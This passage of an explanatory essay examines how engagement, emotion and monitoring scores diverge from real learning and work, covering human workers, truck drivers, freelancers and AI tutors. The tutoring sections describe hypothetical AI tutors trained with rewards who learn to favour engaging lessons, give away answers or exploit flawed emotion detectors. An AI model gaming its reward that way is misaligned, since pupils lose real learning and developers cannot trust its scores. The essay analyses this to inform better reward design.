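| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |

Every 0.1 units of effort that she moves from real work to display raises her score by 0.04 and reduces her real work by 0.1. If her pay depends only on the score, she earns the most by doing no real work. With a fixed wage, she might put in only 0.8 units of effort, but the employer would be much better off if she spent all of it on real work.

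This score could have passed a validation study. Suppose every worker divided their effort equally between work and display before the company tied pay to the score. A worker with 0.8 units of effort would do 0.4 units of real work and score 0.40, while one with 0.6 units would do 0.3 and score 0.30. The score would rank the staff exactly in order of real work. Once pay depends on it, the second worker can put all her effort into display and score 0.42, above her colleague's 0.40, while doing no real work.

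The example is extreme. Most people care about doing their job properly, and a smile may take no effort away from getting an order right. If the formula were 0.7 parts real work and 0.3 parts display, paying by the score would push workers toward real work. The harm depends on how much of the score comes from display and how much effort display takes away from other work. Display is likely to make up a large share of the score when the software analyzes only a face or only a voice.

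### A tutor with a choice of lessons

Suppose a tutoring program can offer either a lively lesson, with an engagement score of 80 and a learning gain of 4 points, or a hard exercise, with an engagement score of 60 and a learning gain of 7 points. Its developers train it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a higher reward. If the reward is the engagement score, the program will learn to choose the lively lesson. After ten sessions, its pupils will have gained 40 points instead of the 70 they would have gained from the hard exercises.

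This can happen without anyone cheating, even if the engagement score is perfectly accurate. Adding learning to the reward doesn't always solve the problem. If the reward is the engagement score plus five times the learning gain, the lively lesson gets 100 and the hard exercise gets 95. The program would choose the hard exercise only if the developers multiplied the gain by more than about 6.7.

But developers can't ignore engagement, because pupils who give up stop learning. If the hard exercises drove a pupil away after five lessons, she would gain 35 points, fewer than from ten lively lessons. Alternating between the two for ten lessons would give her 55. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) argues for this kind of balance. Its tutor takes into account how likely a learner is to stay engaged, starts with the basics and adds harder material gradually. The learner finishes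 a 28-day course with this tutor but drops out early under two programs that ignore engagement. However, the same learner takes the course under each program, so the comparison must be a simulation, and the result depends on how the researchers modeled dropping out.

### Useful confusion

A dashboard would probably score confusion as a bad sign, yet D'Mello and Graesser (2014) describe three experiments in which it accompanied better learning. Learners discussed flawed research studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. In some conversations, the characters disagreed and asked the learner who was right. Learners who were confused by the disagreements learned substantially more from these conversations than from ones without disagreement. They were also better at finding flaws in quite different studies. The disagreements made no difference for learners who were not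 confused.

The researchers controlled which conversations contained a disagreement, but not who became confused. The confused learners may have been following the conversation more closely, so the experiments do not prove that confusion itself helps. D'Mello and Graesser attribute the benefit to the thinking that confusion prompts, not to the feeling. They caution that laboratory results may not carry over to classrooms.

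How long the confusion lasts seems to matter. In another study, learners diagnosed faults in devices and later judged from videos of their own faces how confused they had been from moment to moment. Those whose confusion rose and then faded did better on a comprehension test than those whose confusion kept growing. D'Mello and Graesser expect confusion that lasts too long to turn into frustration and then boredom.

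A tutor whose reward fell whenever a pupil looked confused would learn to avoid difficult ideas or explain them before the pupil had tried to work them out. If the reward rose with confusion instead, the tutor would learn to leave pupils stuck. Confusion is also common in good teaching. It made up a third of the emotions researchers noted in 50 hours of recorded sessions with expert human tutors.

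### Feeling that one has learned

Students can also misjudge how much a lesson has taught them. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared polished physics lectures with active classes, in which students worked on problems themselves. In the 12th week of a course, the researchers randomly split students between the two methods, then swapped the groups for a later class (Harvard, *Lessons in learning*, 2019). The content was the same for both groups. After each class, students took a 12-question multiple-choice test and rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a lot from this lecture".

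In a study by Deslauriers and colleagues, students scored higher after active classes but felt they had learned more from lectures. The researchers think students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly. They warn that judging teaching by how much students feel they have learned could favor worse methods. Better emotion recognition would not have helped, because even perfect predictions of those feelings would have favored the lectures.

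*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. But the mismatch does not occur everywhere. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that these older students may have been better at judging their own learning. Harvard's own students also came to like active classes, and overall course ratings rose in the courses that adopted them. A tutor that tried active exercises for a week and kept whatever students rated highest might therefore drop the exercises too soon.

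### What recent tutors optimize

Recent research on AI tutors relies mostly on transcripts and usage records instead of cameras, but developers still have to choose what to reward. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) built a program that chooses among 20 sets of instructions for a tutor used by Dutch high school students. The program's reward is a score based on 14 features of the conversation, such as whether the student shows understanding or curiosity. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judges these features from the transcript.

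With simulated students, the program scored 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the tutor's usual instructions. With real students, it did no better than those instructions (0.565 against 0.569), and Chang and colleagues report no statistically significant gain in learning outcomes. The score also depends heavily on the student. Simulated conversations averaged 0.733 with motivated students and 0.544 with unmotivated ones, a gap four times as large as the program's advantage in the simulation. A school that used such a score to compare tutors could mistake differences between their pupils for differences in tutoring.

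The program shortened longer conversations by about three turns, which Chang and colleagues count as greater efficiency. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) instead counts more time with a tutor as more engagement. Students in that study could choose how long to keep working. Those using one tutor had longer sessions and somewhat higher test results than those using a similar version. But students' grades depended on effort, which gave them a reason to stay longer even if they were not absorbed in the work.

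Satisfaction is another possible target. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) uses simulated students who react to each thing the tutor says. One of them likes to work out answers and gets annoyed when the tutor lectures. AI judges check whether the student is satisfied or objects, whether the tutor's facts are right, and which of two conversations better fits the student's preferences. This student's preference for working out answers may well be good for learning. But a student who prefers quick answers would teach the tutor to give them, and none of these checks would measure whether either student had learned anything.

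What people like, what they think is good for them and what they use can all differ. In *AI Twin* (2026), 20 people practiced English with several versions of a program. Nine thought a version with direct corrections was best for learning, and nine chose one in which they talked with an AI version of themselves. Learners often preferred the AI twin even when they thought direct corrections taught them more. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students rated an AI format highly for usability, but few chose it for a graded homework problem. The researchers suggest that students working for a grade want the necessary information with as little interaction as possible. A company that rewarded its tutor for being used during homework might therefore get one that just gives answers.

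The best evidence from ordinary use comes from an app that teaches beginners how to perform Muslim prayer. *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System* (Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned more than 5,700 learners to three ways of choosing the next item. Recommendations based on what similar learners had liked brought people back for the most sessions, but learners who followed a fixed sequence designed by the app's makers reached the highest mastery scores. The study lasted only two weeks, and the mastery score was the sum of a learner's best quiz results for each skill, counting zero for skills with no quiz result. A sequence that led people through more quizzes could therefore raise the score without teaching each skill better.

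### When learning is the reward

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) points out that a tutor rewarded for students' correct answers could easily raise their accuracy by giving away the solution, so its researchers also rewarded good teaching practice. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) combined the predicted chance of a correct reply with a rating of the tutor's teaching. Its researchers suggest adding estimates of students' emotions and engagement to the reward in future. If those estimates were as unreliable as most emotion detectors, a tutor could learn to exploit their errors.

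*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes a tutor whose reward is the student's learning gain. How the researchers measure learning determines whether this reward leads the tutor to teach or simply give answers. During training, the student was a fixed AI model that could not become discouraged, so the tutor had no incentive to encourage it. A real pupil might need encouragement to continue.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on LLM tutors and finds that studies often judge teaching quality but much less often measure what people learn, especially whether they remember it later or can apply it elsewhere. The studies with people show that these tutors can improve learning under some conditions.

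Pupils also respond to what the software rewards. The pupils described earlier, who click through hints until a program reveals the answer, would raise any engagement score that counted clicks or completed problems. Students can also fake interest in front of a teacher. *Development of a self-report instrument for measuring in-class student engagement*, a study at two pharmacy schools, concludes that pretending to engage is a significant problem that teachers have not recognized.

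### Monitoring and performance at work

Most research on workplace monitoring is about software that tracks tasks, calls, locations or keystrokes, not emotions. It shows what happens when workers know that a machine is recording them, as they also do when emotion recognition is used.

A 2022 meta-analysis led by Daniel Ravid, which combined studies with more than 23,000 people, found no link between monitoring and performance, but monitored people tended to report more stress, according to Scientific American. An earlier version by Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, covered 17,512 people. The correlation between monitoring and overall performance was 0.05, which was not statistically significant. There was a small but significant correlation of 0.11 with performance of the main task. The correlation with stress was 0.19.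 If half of the people were monitored, a correlation of that size would mean their average stress was about 0.4 standard deviations higher than that of the others.

In a 2024 review of the field, *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, König reached much the same conclusion. Monitoring seemed to have a neutral effect on performance overall, with slightly more strain and slightly worse attitudes to the job. König suggests that the effects may be small because opposing ones cancel out, since monitoring might make some people work harder and others resentful. He told Knowable Magazine, in an article republished by Scientific American, that workers may improve briefly but then return to their usual routines.

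In a more favorable result, *The Invisible Eye?* reports that call-center workers did better on measures of call quality when assessments were closer together. Frequent feedback may have helped, or workers may have paid more attention to whatever the assessments covered. The second would be good for the company only if those measures capture most of what customers need.

American truck drivers provide a clearer test of the multitask model. Since December 18, 2017, nearly all large trucks in the United States have had to carry electronic devices that record working hours. The government had estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* (University of Arkansas) describes a study that compared small companies with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier, using data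 from 4 million roadside inspections and all crashes that had to be reported to the federal government.

Among companies with a single truck, violations of the limits on working hours fell by 43%. But violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, rose by 26%, probably because drivers tried to cover more miles in the hours they had left. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' account in MHL News, adds that the worst violations of the hours rules fell by more than half once the government strictly enforced the mandate. Small companies' crashes did not fall and may have risen. Scientific American's account of the same research is less cautious and states that monitored drivers were more likely to crash.

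The devices measured working hours accurately. Drivers obeyed the rule on hours but broke other rules that the devices didn't track.

### The Upwork experiment

A randomized trial gives some support to monitoring. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) studied remote freelancers hired through the online marketplace Upwork. Clark's *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success* reports that there were 434 workers. All of them started out with software monitoring their activity. The researchers separated the more and less productive workers and randomly decided who would stay under surveillance and whether to link that decision to their performance.

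High performers who could switch the software off but weren't told why were about 17% less productive than high performers who remained under surveillance. Monitoring may have been helping, or they may have taken the unexplained change as a sign that managers had lost interest in their work. Productivity did not fall when managers told high performers that they had earned the freedom by working well, which supports the second explanation.

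Less productive workers showed the opposite pattern. Those who had to keep using the software without an explanation were about 17% less productive than workers who could opt out. Kala and Lyons found no significant average effect of surveillance on performance, so their results support explaining a monitoring decision more than they support monitoring. The results do not show how workers would react to a camera that judged their mood, which might be harder to justify.

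### Managing one's expression

Workers who resent monitoring can resist it. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) describes workers who obscured what they were doing, deliberately worked slowly, complained together or quit. The Scientific American article gives the example of people who tap their keyboards now and then while reading a book at lunch. Workers monitored by an emotion-reading camera could similarly smile whenever its light comes on.

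There is less evidence about emotion-reading systems. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) reports interviews with 15 American workers, who saw such systems as a deep violation of privacy. It concludes that workers may control the emotions they show to keep their real feelings private, and that the systems may pressure them to display the emotions their employers expect. Fifteen interviews can reveal these motives, but not how common they are or how much they would change the scores.

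In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) asked 400 students what harm they would expect if AI inferred personal information, such as personality or emotional state, and used it to predict course dropouts or choose job candidates. Women, older participants and non-white participants expressed more concern overall. Expected harm can affect whether people accept a system, but it is not evidence that the harm has occurred.

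Field studies of ordinary monitoring show that people can shift effort toward whatever the employer or the law measures. For emotion and attention scores, the most direct evidence is anecdotal, such as reports that pupils in Hangzhou held back yawns. Economic theory and the truck-driver study make it plausible that paying workers by an emotion score would make them smile more and serve customers worse, but this is still a prediction.

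An employer could test the prediction by randomly assigning its branches to two groups, one where the score affects bonuses and one where managers never see it. It would then compare scores, customers' ratings, mistakes and resignations between the two groups. If only the scores improved, workers would have learned to raise their scores without doing better work.

### Checking scores against results

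Employers and schools can regularly check whether a higher score still goes with better results. Askarbekuly and colleagues built this into their app by linking each quiz to a skill, so the same records show both how often people return and how well they do. To audit the tutor with two kinds of lessons, a school would randomly assign lively lessons to some pupils and hard exercises to others. Otherwise, the tutor might reserve the hard exercises for stronger pupils, which would make the comparison unfair.

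If learning gains had a standard deviation of 10 points, the audit would need about 175 pupils in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference between gains of 4 and 7 points. That is too many for one class, but easy for a large online platform. The pupils should take the test later and without the tutor's help, so that the tutor can't improve the result by giving away answers.

The outcome can itself become a target. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. Audits are therefore more trustworthy if the people or programs under review cannot influence the test and the questions change.

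### Using scores only for groups

Group scores give each person less incentive to put on a display. If the worker in the earlier example moved all her effort from real work to display, her own score would rise by 0.4, but the average for a team of 20 would rise by only 0.02. She would gain very little if a bonus depended on that average.

But her manager might gain a lot by telling all 20 people to smile more, if the manager's bonus depends on the average. The hallway screen in Hangzhou compared whole classes, which could have put the same pressure on teachers. A small group's score can also reveal an individual's, as when only one person works a shift. Group scores are safer for finding a problem, such as a lesson in which many pupils lose interest, than for deciding which manager or teacher deserves a raise.

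Who can see the individual data also matters. FAU's *Article published* (2025) summarizes a study in which 886 people considered workplace scenarios. They expected more anxiety about being judged, and were less willing to accept monitoring, when managers had access to the data. The scenarios were hypothetical, but the responses suggest that showing managers an average would not reassure workers if managers could still open individual scores.

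### Keeping scores out of rewards

The multitask model gives the strongest reason not to base pay or grades on a score that misses essential work. The 2020 analysis by Ravid and colleagues offers some evidence by comparing studies according to the stated purpose of the monitoring. The table shows the average correlation between being monitored and each outcome. An asterisk marks results that are statistically different from zero:

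| Stated purpose | Attitudes to the job | Performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging performance or preventing losses | −0.20* | 0.05 | 0.15* |
| Training and development | 0.20 | Too few studies | No studies |
| Safety or record-keeping | 0.05* | 0.16* | 0.16 |
| None given | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.19* |

Monitoring to judge people was associated with worse attitudes and no clear gain in performance. The result for monitoring to train people looks much better, but it comes from only three studies and could be due to chance. None of the training studies measured stress, so the analysis doesn't show that coaching workers with a score is less stressful than grading them with it.

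A promise not to use scores in decisions can also be hard to keep. A manager who has seen an employee's low friendliness score may remember it when deciding on a promotion. Showing the score only to the employee would be a stronger safeguard. In a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring, said expression-tracking cameras could be useful if employers did not use them for "negative feedback". He also thinks workers are less likely to object if they have a say in the decision.

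This safeguard has a drawback when a score measures a real danger. In the trial of fatigue cameras in trucks, recorded fatigue fell more when the employer also received alerts than when only the driver was warned. An employer who never sees the alerts cannot send a sleepy driver home. The case for sharing alerts rests on the link between closed eyes and crashes, and no comparable evidence supports sharing a friendliness score.

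Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest separating tasks that are easy to measure from tasks that are not. A school could let software drill multiplication tables, where a short quiz measures most of what matters, and reward the program for students' correct answers on later quizzes. A teacher with no such target could teach students to solve unfamiliar problems.

For teaching software, keeping an engagement score out of rewards means leaving it out of the training objective. Developers could still use the score to find exercises where many pupils seem to lose interest. They would then have to ask some of those pupils whether the exercise was dull, confusing or just hard before deciding whether to change it.
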